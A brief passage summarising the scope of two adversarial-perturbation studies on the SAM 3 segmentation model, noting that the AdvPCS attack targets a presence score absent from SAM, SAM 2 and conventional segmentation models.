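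Neither study transferred a perturbation from SAM 3 to a model outside the SAM 3 family. According to the AdvPCS paper, its attack may not work on SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmentation models, because it targets a presence score that those models lack.
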